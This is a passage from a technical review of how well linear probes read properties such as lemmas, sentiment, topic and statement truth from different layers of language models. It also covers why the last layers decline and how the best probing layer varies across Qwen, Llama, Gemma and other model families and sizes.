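Probes predicted lemmas most accurately in the first few layers, at 80–100%, and their accuracy fell with depth. The size of the drop varied widely by model and language. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a later relative of BERT, but stayed fairly high in the deeper layers of Pythia-6.9B. Turkish had the steepest decline, from 95% to 25%, while Russian fell only to 60–80%.

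Inflection accuracy hardly changed with depth, staying between 90% and 100% in all the English models and between 85% and 92% in Turkish. For a property like this, reading the last layer loses almost no accuracy.

A neural network with 64 hidden units predicted lemmas more accurately than the linear probe, and its accuracy fell less with depth. Li and Subramani concluded that later layers encode lemmas in an increasingly nonlinear way. So at least part of the linear probe's drop in accuracy comes from a change in how lemmas are encoded rather than a loss of information.

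The type of probe even changed the curve for inflection. The linear probe and the neural network gave almost identical flat curves, but random forests, which combine many decision trees, were only 65–90% accurate and tended to get worse with depth. Anyone choosing a layer should therefore run the sweep with the type of probe they plan to use.

Rizwan and colleagues used a stricter test of word information, in which a probe had to identify the exact token the model read at a given position. Their probe computes z = Wh + b from the activation vector h, then compares z with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary by cosine similarity.

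Token identity was also easiest to read in the earliest layers. Accuracy was lowest around the middle half of the model, partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the end. The choice of label may explain why Li and Subramani found a steady decline instead, since "walk" and "walked" share a lemma but are different tokens. The models, texts and form of the probe also differed.

Based on both sweeps, a probe for word identity should read a layer close to the bottom. This matters for safety probes when particular words predict the label. If every harmful prompt in a dataset mentions a weapon and no harmless one does, a probe on even a very early layer will score well, and the layer curve will look more like one for word identity than one for harmfulness.

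### Sentiment gains from the middle, and topic loses

Odonnat and colleagues published accuracies for each task and model at the last layer and at 60% depth. Of their 24 tasks, eight are about sentiment and ten sort news articles, tweets or encyclopaedia entries by subject. The other six cover clickbait, sarcasm, two kinds of legal text and whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. Averaging the accuracies within these groups is much more informative than taking the overall mean. Changes are again in percentage points relative to the last layer.

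| Kind of label | Tasks | Average change at 60% depth | Range of task averages | Model–task pairs where 60% depth won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8 | +3.8 | +2.0 to +8.9 | 66 of 72 |
| Topic | 10 | −1.2 | −4.7 to +0.6 | 35 of 90 |
| Other | 6 | −1.1 | −5.4 to +1.3 | 26 of 54 |

All eight sentiment tasks had better average results at 60% depth than at the last layer. The largest gain was on PolEmo, a set of Polish reviews, where average accuracy rose from 44.3% at the last layer to 53.2% at 60% depth. Topic results were better at the last layer more often than not. Sorting tweets by topic worked better there in all nine models, with the largest difference, 11.1 points, in Qwen3 1.7B.

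Language doesn't explain the split between sentiment and topic tasks, which also appears within English. Only four of the 24 tasks are in English. At 60% depth, the two on sentiment (financial news and poems) gained 2.2 and 2.0 points, while the two on topic (encyclopaedia entries and tweets) lost 2.2 and 4.7.

The last layer may do well on topic because its vectors help predict the next word, and likely next words reveal more about a text's subject than about the writer's opinion. Nobody has tested that explanation on these tasks. It also doesn't obviously explain the results in the "other" group, where the last layer scored highest on Italian legal rulings in all nine models and 60% depth scored highest on Indonesian clickbait in all nine.

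These comparisons cover only two depths, so even when the last layer beats the layer at 60% depth, a layer between them could beat both. The late peaks that Rizwan and colleagues found suggest this. The topic results are therefore evidence against the middle of the model, but they don't show that the last layer is best.

None of the 24 labels is deception or a harmful request, and we can't infer where to read those from the results for sentiment. The best depth already varies widely among properties closer to safety work. In Minerva-7B, the falsehood probe peaked at 32% depth, while in Qwen3-4B, the probe that predicted how much of the answer remained was most accurate in the upper third of the layers. The last layer is often not the best one to read. Middle layers tend to be better, but their advantage is clear for sentiment and absent for topic.

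## Why the last layers turn toward predicting the next token

The usual explanation for weak probe scores at the last layer is that the model uses that layer's output only to predict the next token, whereas later blocks can use a middle layer's output in many ways.

### The single-reader argument

After block 12 of a 24-block model, the remaining twelve blocks all build on each token's residual vector. Their attention layers can also copy content from that vector to later tokens. So what block 12 adds at one token can influence the model's prediction there and at every later token.

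After block 24, no blocks remain, and the model uses each token's vector only to score the next token.

The training signal follows the same routes. Write ℓ_s for the loss on the prediction at position s, and h_t(l) for the residual vector at position t after block l. In a model with L blocks, the gradient that reaches this vector is

∂Loss/∂h_t(l) = sum over s ≥ t of ∂ℓ_s/∂h_t(l), for l < L

∂Loss/∂h_t(L) = ∂ℓ_t/∂h_t(L), for the last layer.

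A middle layer's activation at a given token can affect the loss on every later prediction, whereas the last layer's output at that token affects only the loss on the next token. Training can therefore favour middle-layer content that only becomes useful fifty tokens later, but it can't do that at the last layer.

Suppose a review begins "I hated the food at this". The next word is probably "place" or "restaurant", just as it would be after "I loved the food at this". The writer's opinion matters much more a few words later, when the review reaches "I will" and the model has to choose between "definitely" and "never". A middle layer can store the opinion at "this" for later tokens to use, but the opinion is nearly useless at the last layer, because that layer's output at "this" serves only to predict the next word.

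A leftover feature may even harm the prediction. If the last residual vector contains a leftover feature of size ε along a direction u, the feature changes the vocabulary scores by about ε·W_U·u, where W_U is the unembedding matrix (ignoring the final normalisation). Because the vocabulary is much larger than the residual dimension d, almost every direction changes some scores. Unless the change improves the prediction, training puts pressure on the model to shrink the feature. This pressure is weak along directions that barely affect the scores, so some leftover features could survive there.

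The same reasoning applies to BERT, whose last layer feeds only the parts of the model that perform its two training tasks, which are guessing masked words and judging whether one passage follows another.

But the argument only shows that more varied content would be useful in the middle layers, not that they contain it. In the review example, later tokens could attend directly to "hated" and wouldn't need a copy of the opinion at "this". The argument also doesn't explain why the decline begins well before the end, because even after block 23 one more attention part can still copy from earlier tokens. It could explain an early decline only if converting features to next-token scores took several blocks.

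### Drowning a feature without erasing it

The residual stream only ever adds, so a feature stays in it by default. For a probe with weights w, the score at the last layer is

w · h(L) = w · h(l) + w · (everything that blocks l+1 to L add).

If the later layers' additions are unrelated to the label, they spread out the scores within each class but don't change the gap between the two classes' average scores.

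An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the probe's scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with the same standard deviation σ and with means that are δ apart. The difference between a random positive and a random negative score then has mean δ and standard deviation σ√2, so

AUROC = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ = 2 and σ = 1, the AUROC is Φ(1.41) = 0.92. If later blocks double the spread to σ = 2, it falls to Φ(0.71) = 0.76, even though the class means are still 2 apart.

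A newly trained probe can sometimes undo the damage. If the same interference also shows up along a second direction, the probe can subtract it. For normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ in both classes, the best linear probe reaches

AUROC = Φ(D/√2), with D² = Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two class means. Only interference that the probe can't predict from the rest of the vector reduces D. Finding the right subtraction among thousands of coordinates takes data, though, so drowning should do more harm to a probe with 300 labels than to one with 300,000.

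### Four stages of inference

The logit lens shows how early the residual stream starts to look like the model's final prediction. It skips the remaining blocks and applies the last step to an earlier layer:

p(l) = softmax(W_U · LN(h(l)))

where LN is the final normalisation. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied it to models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, all small by today's standards. They measured how far the prediction at each layer was from the final one. It made little progress in the first half of the model and then moved quickly towards the final prediction. From this and other measurements, they proposed four overlapping stages:

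1. Detokenization: the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the layers up to about the middle build features that may help to predict the next token or later ones.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about halfway, many components together turn those features into candidates for the next token.
4. Residual sharpening: the last few layers adjust the final probabilities.

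The evidence for the last two stages comes from neurons in the feedforward networks. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect on each token's score. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons" strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint of the network and were most common at about 85% depth. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumbered them. The feedforward networks' outputs were also largest shortly before the end, as they would need to be to drown out earlier information.

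Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons may delete features the model no longer needs, which would directly explain why probes get worse. They also suggest that these neurons may rule out unlikely tokens or correct the model's confidence. In some Pythia models, the prediction becomes less certain in the last layers, which fits the confidence explanation. The method for finding suppression neurons measures only their effect on vocabulary scores, so it can't show whether they remove information about sentiment or truthfulness.

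The study's experiments with whole layers are causal. Deleting one layer or swapping two neighbours preserved 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, but removing the first layer broke the models, and so did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. This is good evidence that the first and last layers have special roles in producing the output. It is only indirect evidence about probes, because the experiments measured changes in the models' predictions, not in how well a probe could decode any property.

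### Prediction begins earlier than the logit lens suggests

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. A layer could contain a good prediction in a different form, and the logit lens would miss it. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this by training a small translation for each layer:

h̃(l) = (I + A(l)) · h(l) + b(l)

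Training fits the matrix A(l) and the offset b(l) so that applying the unembedding to h̃(l) reproduces the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Setting both to zero gives the logit lens.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained such lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, the lens's top guess at the first layer matched the model's final choice about 20% of the time, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. With the logit lens, the top guess almost never matched until near the last layer. Common word pairs may account for some of the trained lens's early success, since "New" alone makes "York" a fair guess. Even so, part of the sharp late change in the logit lens results is a change of coordinates rather than the start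 of prediction.

To locate the change, Lombardo and colleagues compared the directions of each lens's strongest corrections between neighbouring layers. The similarity rose with depth, levelled off and then fell. They used this pattern to divide the models into three phases, which on average took up 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth.

In the first phase, the model builds a set of candidate tokens. In the second, it narrows them down. In the third, large updates in a small number of directions align the winning token with the unembedding, and the residual stream's variation concentrates in fewer directions.

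The method partly determines the number of phases, because it looks for one boundary in each half of the model. The position of the second boundary is more informative because it was stable across settings. The last phase also spanned nearly the same number of blocks in shallow and deep models, while the middle phase grew with depth. If the last phase harms probes, the number of blocks remaining after a layer may be a better guide to where to probe than the layer's relative depth.

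The large late updates in a few directions could also explain why earlier layers helped more on Skean and colleagues' tasks, which were mostly similarity-based, than on Odonnat and colleagues' classification tasks. This is still a conjecture, because the three-phase analysis tracks only next-token information.

### Compression in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues looked for an explanation in the middle of the network instead. They measured how varied the token vectors within a prompt are. Put the vectors in the rows of a matrix Z and compute K = ZZᵀ, which contains the dot product of every pair of tokens. The matrix-based entropy is

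S_α(Z) = 1/(1 − α) · log( sum over i of (λ_i / tr K)^α )

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of K and tr K is their sum. They mostly use α = 1, for which the formula becomes the ordinary entropy of the shares p_i = λ_i / tr K:

S_1(Z) = − sum over i of p_i log p_i.

Four equal eigenvalues give an entropy of 2 bits. If one eigenvalue makes up 97% of the total and three others make up 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Low entropy means that most of the variation lies in a few directions, which Skean and colleagues call compression.

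Entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, stayed high throughout BERT, and varied less across layers in Mamba than in Pythia. The dip in Pythia deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger models. AIM, the image model whose probe accuracy peaked in the middle, had a similar dip at the same depth.

Skean and colleagues attributed both the compression and the mid-depth peak in accuracy to next-token or next-patch training, and argued that middle layers do well because they discard noise while keeping what matters. The comparison is suggestive, but these models also differ in ways other than their training objective, and BERT and Mamba have good middle layers without such a sharp dip. The paper leaves the underlying cause of the compression to future research.

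The dip could also come from a few very large vectors. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to each other. If they all have length 1, the entropy is 3.3 bits. If one has length 10 instead, the entropy falls to 0.67 bits, although the tokens are just as distinct as before.

Another measurement by Skean and colleagues fits this possibility. Within each block, they found that entropy dropped markedly in the residual stream, but only mildly before attention and in the separate outputs of attention and the feedforward network. They interpret this as the residual stream filtering out noise. A few oversized vectors in the stream would produce much the same pattern, because the normalisation before attention evens out their lengths. Repeating the measurement on residual vectors scaled to equal length would help to decide between the two explanations.

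### The gap widens during training

If next-token training puts the last layer at a disadvantage, the disadvantage should appear as training proceeds. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested this on seven training checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B.

The prompts list several names, each paired with a one-word task, then add distracting text and ask which task belongs to one of the names. A linear probe reads the last token of the question and predicts the correct task. Guessing at random among the six listed tasks would be right 17% of the time.

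The accuracy gap between the best and last layers grew at every step, reaching 31.7 percentage points. By then, the last-layer probe was about 38% accurate, 2.3 times as accurate as random picking, so the best layer's probe was about 70% accurate.

Training turns the last layer towards the model's own prediction, which can be wrong even when a middle layer contains the right answer. A last-layer probe can therefore do poorly even when its label is the correct next token, without contradicting the single-reader argument. The difference between the model's prediction and the correct answer matters for any probe meant to catch a model's mistakes. In one set of 400 trials, the fully trained model chose the right task only 32% of the time, so the last-layer probe was hardly more accurate than the model itself.

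Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the gap doesn't show that information disappears by the last layer. They also trained one classifier on the last residual vector and another on the vocabulary scores of the candidate answers. They found no clear difference between the two for the fully trained model, so there is no sign that the unembedding itself discards the answer. With only 250 test trials, though, this comparison is quite uncertain.

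The growth of the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Early in training, the model hasn't learned the task and probes do badly at every layer, so the gap has to start near zero. It would then grow if the middle layers gained an advantage for any reason. The study also covers only one artificial task in this much detail.

At the probe's layer, the researchers pushed the residual vector towards the probe's answer and let the remaining blocks run. This corrected 174 of the trained model's 271 errors, while a push of the same size in a random direction corrected 21. Later blocks can therefore act on this information, though they may not use the same direction in normal operation.

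### Predicting words and predicting brain activity

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) compared next-token prediction with the prediction of brain activity. They trained linear models to predict brain recordings of people listening to podcasts from each layer's activations. These linear models are in effect probes, with the brain recordings as labels.

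In all six OPT and Pythia models, a tuned lens predicted the next token best at the last layer. Brain activity was easiest to predict from layers at 40–70% depth. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the most predictive layer and the most descriptive layer move further apart as models get better at prediction. They describe two pressures, first to build a full representation of the text and then to reduce it to a prediction.

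The last layer's position is fixed, so only the peak for brain activity can shift. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 blocks, this peak ended up at layer 12 or 13, depending on the type of recording.

In the OPT models, layers that were better at predicting the next token also tended to be better at predicting brain scans, because both abilities improve through the early layers. In later layers, next-token prediction keeps improving while brain-scan prediction declines.

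Cheng and colleagues also estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's vectors vary. It peaked in the middle layers, close to the layers that best predicted brain activity. This peak does not necessarily contradict the entropy dip that Skean and colleagues found, because intrinsic dimension compares the last tokens of 10,000 separate snippets of text, whereas the entropy curve compares tokens within one prompt. A middle layer could make the tokens of a prompt more alike while making different prompts differ in more ways.

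Most of this evidence is correlational, except for an experiment on the speech model WavLM. Fine-tuning one of its layers to predict brain scans increased both the layer's intrinsic dimension and how much a probe could read about meaning. This supports a causal link between predicting brain activity and representing meaning, but it doesn't test whether next-token training makes the last layers worse, because WavLM learns to fill in masked speech and the researchers didn't vary that objective.

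### Activation scale as a rival explanation

The last layer's vectors might simply be badly scaled for a probe. Doubling every activation doesn't change what a linear probe can separate, because δ and σ both double. But differences in scale between coordinates or tokens can affect pooling and regularisation.

A partial test by Odonnat and colleagues suggests that scale is not the whole problem, because normalising the vectors did not remove the advantage of intermediate layers. When they probed the normalised vector before the feedforward network at every depth, an intermediate layer beat the last one in all nine of their language models. They also compared eight places to read within the last block, two of which give normalised vectors. In eight of the nine models, moving to the best layer of the residual stream gained at least as much as moving to the best of those eight places.

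The first comparison somewhat favours the layers. The researchers picked each winner by its test score, and a typical model in the study has about 32 layers but only eight places per block, so the layers have more chances to produce a high score by luck. Scale probably lowers the raw residual stream's scores, but scale alone can't easily explain the second result, because depth matters even after normalisation.

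### Unfamiliar data and the fine-tuning test

Another possibility is that late layers specialise in the kind of data used in pretraining, whatever the training objective. If so, they would do badly on unfamiliar data, and earlier, more general layers would do better.

The image experiments by Odonnat and colleagues fit this account. Across 18 datasets, the gain from the best combination of layer and place tended to be larger on harder datasets (rank correlation 0.87). The gain was also smaller for model families pretrained on more data. The best combination removed 15.7% of the baseline's errors in the ViT family, which had the least pretraining data, and 7.6% in DINOv3, which had the most.

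Both patterns are correlational, as the researchers point out, because the families also differ in architecture, training objective and data quality. The pattern across datasets has another weakness because a last layer that is already 99% accurate can't improve by five points, so easy datasets are bound to show small gains.

Unfamiliar data explains the language results less convincingly. On the four English tasks, reading at 60% depth helped with sentiment and hurt on topic, yet financial news and tweets are both common kinds of text online. The property being labeled seems to matter as well as how familiar the text is.

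Odonnat and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They probed every layer of a pretrained image model before and after fine-tuning it on data for a new task. Before fine-tuning, probe accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer when the new images differed substantially from the pretraining data. After fine-tuning, it rose steadily towards the last layers.

This is causal evidence that the mid-depth peak depends on training and isn't fixed by the transformer's architecture. It also fits the single-reader argument, because fine-tuning for classification normally trains the last layer to predict the same label that the probe is trained to predict, which recreates the conditions of Alain and Bengio's experiment.

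Odonnat and colleagues cite older research that found a similar effect, called neural collapse, in networks built for a single task. The last layers of these networks move all examples of a class towards a common point, which shrinks the differences within the class. This helps a probe for the trained classes but could harm a probe for anything else. In a language model, the "classes" are next tokens, so two reviews with opposite opinions but the same likely next word would end up closer together.

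But fine-tuning also makes the new images familiar, so the test can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the data. A cleaner test would be to continue training on the new images with the original objective and no labels. If accuracy still peaked in the middle layers, unfamiliar data couldn't be the main cause.

A second check of the single-reader argument would be to fine-tune a language model to classify sentiment from its last layer, then probe it for both sentiment and an unrelated property. If the argument is right, the layer where sentiment is easiest to read should move to the end of the network, while the unrelated property should remain easier to read in earlier layers.

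## How the best layer differs across model families and sizes

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, read every layer of seven base models from the Qwen2.5 family, meaning models with no further training to follow instructions. The smallest has half a billion parameters and 24 blocks, and the largest 72 billion parameters and 80 blocks.

### Seven sizes of Qwen2.5

The probe had to separate true statements from false ones. Wu and Wei built the statements from a public collection of facts, in pairs that differ only in the answer. In one pair, the statements give the right and wrong branch of the military for the same man. There are 37 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and record labels. No kind appears in both the training data and the test data, so the probe is tested on kinds of fact it wasn't trained on.

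The probe is a logistic regression on the last token of the prompt, trained here with 100,000 labels. Its error is 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect. The relative depths and distances in the table are calculated from the layer numbers.

| Model | Blocks | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers to the end | Error saved against the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 8 | 0.084 |
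| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 10 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 9 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 17 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 19 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.018 |

The best layer is always in the upper half of the model, but before the very end. Reading too early can be much worse than reading too late. The error at the first layer was between 0.40 and 0.48, close to chance, while the error at the last layer of the 72B model was only 0.018 higher than at its best layer.

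The 1.5B and 7B models have the same number of blocks, and their best layers are 18 and 19. In this one pair, making the model wider without making it deeper hardly moved the best layer.

Wu and Wei don't say which data they used to pick the best layers. For their main experiments, they say only that they chose the probe's layer from five depths, separately for each random seed. If the best layer is the lowest point on the plotted error curve, the savings in the table are slightly too large, because the lowest of many noisy scores is low partly by luck.

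The bias is probably small. The main test set has 36,000 statements. If the layer sweep used it, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.9 would be about 0.002, well below even the 0.018 gap between the best and last layers in the 72B model. That is precise enough to show that the last layer is worse, but it may not separate the best layer from its neighbours. The true uncertainty is larger, because the statements cover a limited number of kinds of fact and a different selection could change how AUROC varies across layers.

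### Does the choice matter less in larger models?

Moving the probe from the last layer to the best one reduces the error by 0.084 in the smallest model and 0.018 in the largest, though the reduction doesn't shrink at every step in size. The total error falls as well, so the move removes roughly the same proportion of it, between a fifth and a quarter, in both the 0.5B and 72B models. This estimate uses the scores that Wu and Wei give for a million labels, where the single-layer probe's error is about 0.26 in the 0.5B model and about 0.06 in the 72B model. Both errors would be slightly higher with 100,000 labels. Adding the reductions to these errors gives the approximate error at the last layer.

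Whether a layer sweep is worth doing to lower the error by 0.018 depends on what else the same effort could achieve. Wu and Wei also tried replacing the last token with a weighted average over the last 64 positions, with the weights learned from the labels. With 10,000 labels, this lowered the error by 0.046 in the 1.5B model, 0.040 in the 7B model and 0.025 in the 32B model. In the 32B model, the weighted average helped about as much as moving from the last layer to the best one. With only 100 labels, the last token alone did better in all three models.

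Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network on the same layer barely changed the average AUROC across 13 models, even with a million labels.

### Relative depth or distance from the end

Sweeping the layers of a small model and applying the result to a larger one takes less compute than sweeping the larger one. Researchers can match layers by relative depth, such as two-thirds of the way up each model, or by distance from the final layer. Matching by distance from the final layer makes sense if the last phase of prediction harms probes, because Lombardo and colleagues found that this phase takes up about the same number of blocks in shallow and deep models.

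*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* supports keeping the distance from the end of the model the same across sizes. It tested whether probes could detect wrong answers from three sizes of Qwen3, the generation after Qwen2.5, on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. The median best layer over the three sets of questions was 19 of 28 in the 0.6B model and 25 of 36 in the 8B model. In the 32B model, it was 53 of 64 for a probe that reads the model before it answers and 57 of 64 for one that reads it afterwards. The relative depth rises from 0.68 to as much as 0.89, while the distance from the end stays between 7 and 11 layers.

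The Qwen2.5 results don't fit this pattern. The distance is 8 to 10 layers in the four smallest models and 16 to 19 in the three largest. The next table shows both rules applied to the larger models, 7B and up in Qwen2.5 and 8B and up in Qwen3.

| Larger model | Best layer | Keeping relative depth | Missed by | Keeping distance from the end | Missed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31 | 33 | 2 | 39 | 8 |
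| Qwen2.5 32B | 45 | 43 | 2 | 55 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64 | 54 | 10 | 71 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B, before the answer | 53 | 44 | 9 | 53 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B, after the answer | 57 | 44 | 13 | 53 | 4 |

Relative depth predicts the best layer more accurately than distance in the 14B and 32B models of Qwen2.5, but distance is more accurate in the 72B model and in Qwen3. When each of the seven Qwen2.5 models is used in turn to predict the best layer in the other six, relative depth is off by 3.3 layers on average and distance by 5.3.

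But comparing the rules by how many layers they miss by may make the distance rule look worse than it is. In the three large Qwen2.5 models, it predicts a layer later than the best one. If the error keeps rising from the best layer to the last, reading the predicted layer adds less error than reading the last layer, so less than 0.025. In the 72B model, the relative-depth rule picks a layer ten layers too early, and errors can grow much larger in that direction. The published numbers don't show how much error those ten layers add.

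The two studies use different generations of Qwen and different kinds of labels. Wu and Wei label whether a given statement is true, while *PEP* labels whether the model's own answer is wrong. The best layer also depends heavily on the kind of question. When *PEP* takes medians over the three model sizes instead, the best layer after the answer is 15 layers from the end for trivia, 9 for mathematics and 3 for medical questions. The distance of 7 to 11 layers seems steady only because it averages over these kinds of question.

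Some of those best layers may be meaningless. On medical questions, the linear probe on the 0.6B model had an AUROC of 0.514, which is hardly better than chance. When a probe can't read a property, the highest point on its layer curve is due to chance, and here that layer is one of only three values used to compute a median. Even where the probe works, the validation sets have 1,000 questions each, so the standard error of an AUROC around 0.75 is at least 0.015. If the AUROC changes by less than that over ten layers, the curve can't show which of them is best.

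Together, the two rules narrow the search for the best layer in a new model, but neither is reliable enough to pick a single layer. In three of the five rows above, the best layer lies within the range between the two predictions, and in the other two it is at most four layers outside that range.

### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Wu and Wei tested other families too, but published best layers only for Qwen2.5. Odonnat and colleagues made the widest comparison of layers across families and found that the best depth was around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. They picked these depths by test accuracy, averaged over their 24 classification tasks. The depths are for probes that read the normalised vector just before each feedforward network rather than the residual stream.

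The 70% figure for Qwen3 is close to other results for Qwen. In Qwen3-8B, 70% depth is the 25th of 36 blocks, which is also the median best layer in *PEP*. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer for probing truth is at 68% depth. These studies used different labels and token positions, so their agreement is some evidence that around 70% is a good starting point for Qwen models of this size.

Moving from 50% to 70% depth in a 36-block model means moving up seven blocks, but this has little effect on average accuracy, which is evidently quite flat around its peak. Odonnat and colleagues also tried reading the normalised vector at 60% depth in every model. Accuracy was between 0 and 0.7 percentage points lower than with each model's best combination of layer and place in the block, and 0.4 points lower on average. Because they chose the best combinations on the test data, the real loss is probably even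 smaller.

Averages over 24 tasks can hide larger differences between families. The next table splits the residual-stream results by model, using the published accuracies for the eight sentiment tasks and the ten topic tasks. Each number is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from reading at 60% depth instead of at the last layer.

| Model | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | +4.6 | −1.7 |
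| Qwen3 4B | +4.2 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | +5.2 | −1.7 |
| Llama 3 1B | +3.7 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 3B | +4.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | +4.7 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | +3.1 | −2.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.0 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.6 | +0.8 |

Sentiment was easier to read at 60% depth than at the last layer in all nine models. For topic, the last layer's advantage shrank with model size in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and the largest model in each family did slightly better at 60% depth. Qwen3 showed no such trend. The Llama 3 1B result depends heavily on the small Siswati news task, but the last layer's advantage is still 1.6 points without that task, so the trend remains.

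Model families differ most clearly when the probe sorts encyclopaedia entries by subject. Reading at 60% depth instead of the last layer lowered accuracy by 5.0 to 8.9 points in the three Qwen3 models and raised it by 1.5 to 2.0 points in the three Llama 3 models. Accuracy moved in the same direction at all three sizes within each family, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When the probe sorted tweets by topic, reading at 60% depth lowered accuracy by 8.0 to 11.1 points in Qwen3 and by less than one point in Llama 3.

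This may be because 60% depth comes before the peak in Qwen3 and after it in Llama 3. If so, reading a few blocks higher would recover some of the loss in Qwen3. Switching to the normalised vector at the same depth recovered only part of the loss on the encyclopaedia task, so the form of the vector can't fully explain it.

The effect of model size also differs between studies. In Wu and Wei's sweep of Qwen2.5, switching from the last layer to each model's best layer reduced error by less as the models grew. Odonnat and colleagues instead moved to a fixed 60% depth in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and the average gain grew with size. The studies also used different labels and pooling, and Odonnat and colleagues trained their probes on far fewer examples. So there isn't yet a general rule for how much the choice of layer matters in larger models.

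### Some families are easier to read than others

A model can also have a weak signal at every layer. Wu and Wei measured this on truth with a second type of probe, which reads all layers and all tokens at once. Differences in its score between families can't come from a poor choice of layer. They trained it on 20 base models from five families and found that, within each family, the error with a million labels fell roughly as a power law in model size:

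E(N) = A · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error of a one-billion-parameter model, and α is how quickly the error falls with size. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 2^(−α). The third column below applies each family's fitted values to a model with eight billion parameters. The last column gives the number of labels needed to get halfway from chance to the lowest error such a model can reach.

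| Family | Error multiplied by, per doubling of size | Predicted error at 8B | Labels to get halfway at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.057 | about 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.79 | 0.072 | 440 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.93 | 0.086 | 510 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 | 0.094 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.89 | 0.106 | 1,000 |

At the same size, the predicted error in OLMo-3 is nearly twice that in Qwen3.5. This gap is about as large as the one between the 7B and 72B models of Qwen2.5, whose predicted errors are 0.095 and 0.058. The rates of improvement are less certain for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3, which have only two and three sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, compared with 0.22 when they fitted it to all seven sizes together.

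The improvement with size doesn't seem to come from depth. In three pairs of models with equal numbers of blocks but different parameter counts, the single-layer probe had a lower error in the larger model on all six of Wu and Wei's safety tasks, by about 40% on average. The tasks include detecting harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, so the improvement isn't limited to factual knowledge.

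Some of the difference between families is due to training. Wu and Wei probed OLMo-3 7B at several points during its pretraining, using a single-layer probe and a million labels. The architecture stayed the same throughout, but the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.111 in the released base model. Further training to follow instructions lowered it to 0.096.

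Truth is also an unusual property, because a model that never learned a fact can't represent whether a statement about it is true. Wu and Wei chose both obscure and famous subjects, so a model with lower error on their truth task may know more facts rather than represent truth in a way that is easier to read.

When the label depends on the model's own answers, larger models aren't always easier to read. In *PEP*, the linear probe's AUROC for detecting wrong answers to math problems fell from 0.821 in Qwen3 0.6B to 0.704 in Qwen3 32B, while on medical questions it rose from 0.514 to 0.737. Models of different sizes make different mistakes, so their labels differ and the scores aren't directly comparable.

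*PEP* partly separates the two effects by using one model's activations to judge another model's answers to trivia questions. Its detectors added a few trained vectors to the input before applying a linear probe. For a given model's answers, the detector that read activations from Qwen3 32B, the largest model tested, usually performed best.

Weak signals also make the best layer harder to find. If a property is barely readable in one family and easy to read in another, the first family's curve of probe performance across layers will be flatter relative to its noise, and its peak will vary more between samples. A large gap between two families' best layers is therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless both curves rise clearly above chance and fall clearly on either side of the peak.

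### Encoders and state-space models

Most of these results come from decoders, which predict the next token, but the advantage of intermediate layers isn't specific to decoders. Skean and colleagues also found it in BERT, an encoder whose tokens attend in both directions, and in Mamba, a recurrent design called a state-space model.

Some recent models mix Mamba layers with attention. Wu and Wei tested the 4B and 8B versions of one such family, Nemotron-H, with the single-layer truth probe. The probe's error fell with model size at a rate within the range of the five main families. The probe could use any of five relative depths from 40% to 100%, but Wu and Wei don't report which one it used. The result shows that an ordinary probe works on these hybrid models, but it doesn't show which layer is best.

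In image models, the best place to read is often later than in language models. Odonnat and colleagues compared all layers and all eight places within each block for 270 combinations of an image model and a dataset. The best place was in the last layer more often than in any other, whereas the best average results for language models came from 50–70% depth. In 65% of the combinations, the best place was the activation inside the feedforward network, which isn't part of the residual stream. Model size did not significantly affect how much better the best place did than the last layer's residual stream.

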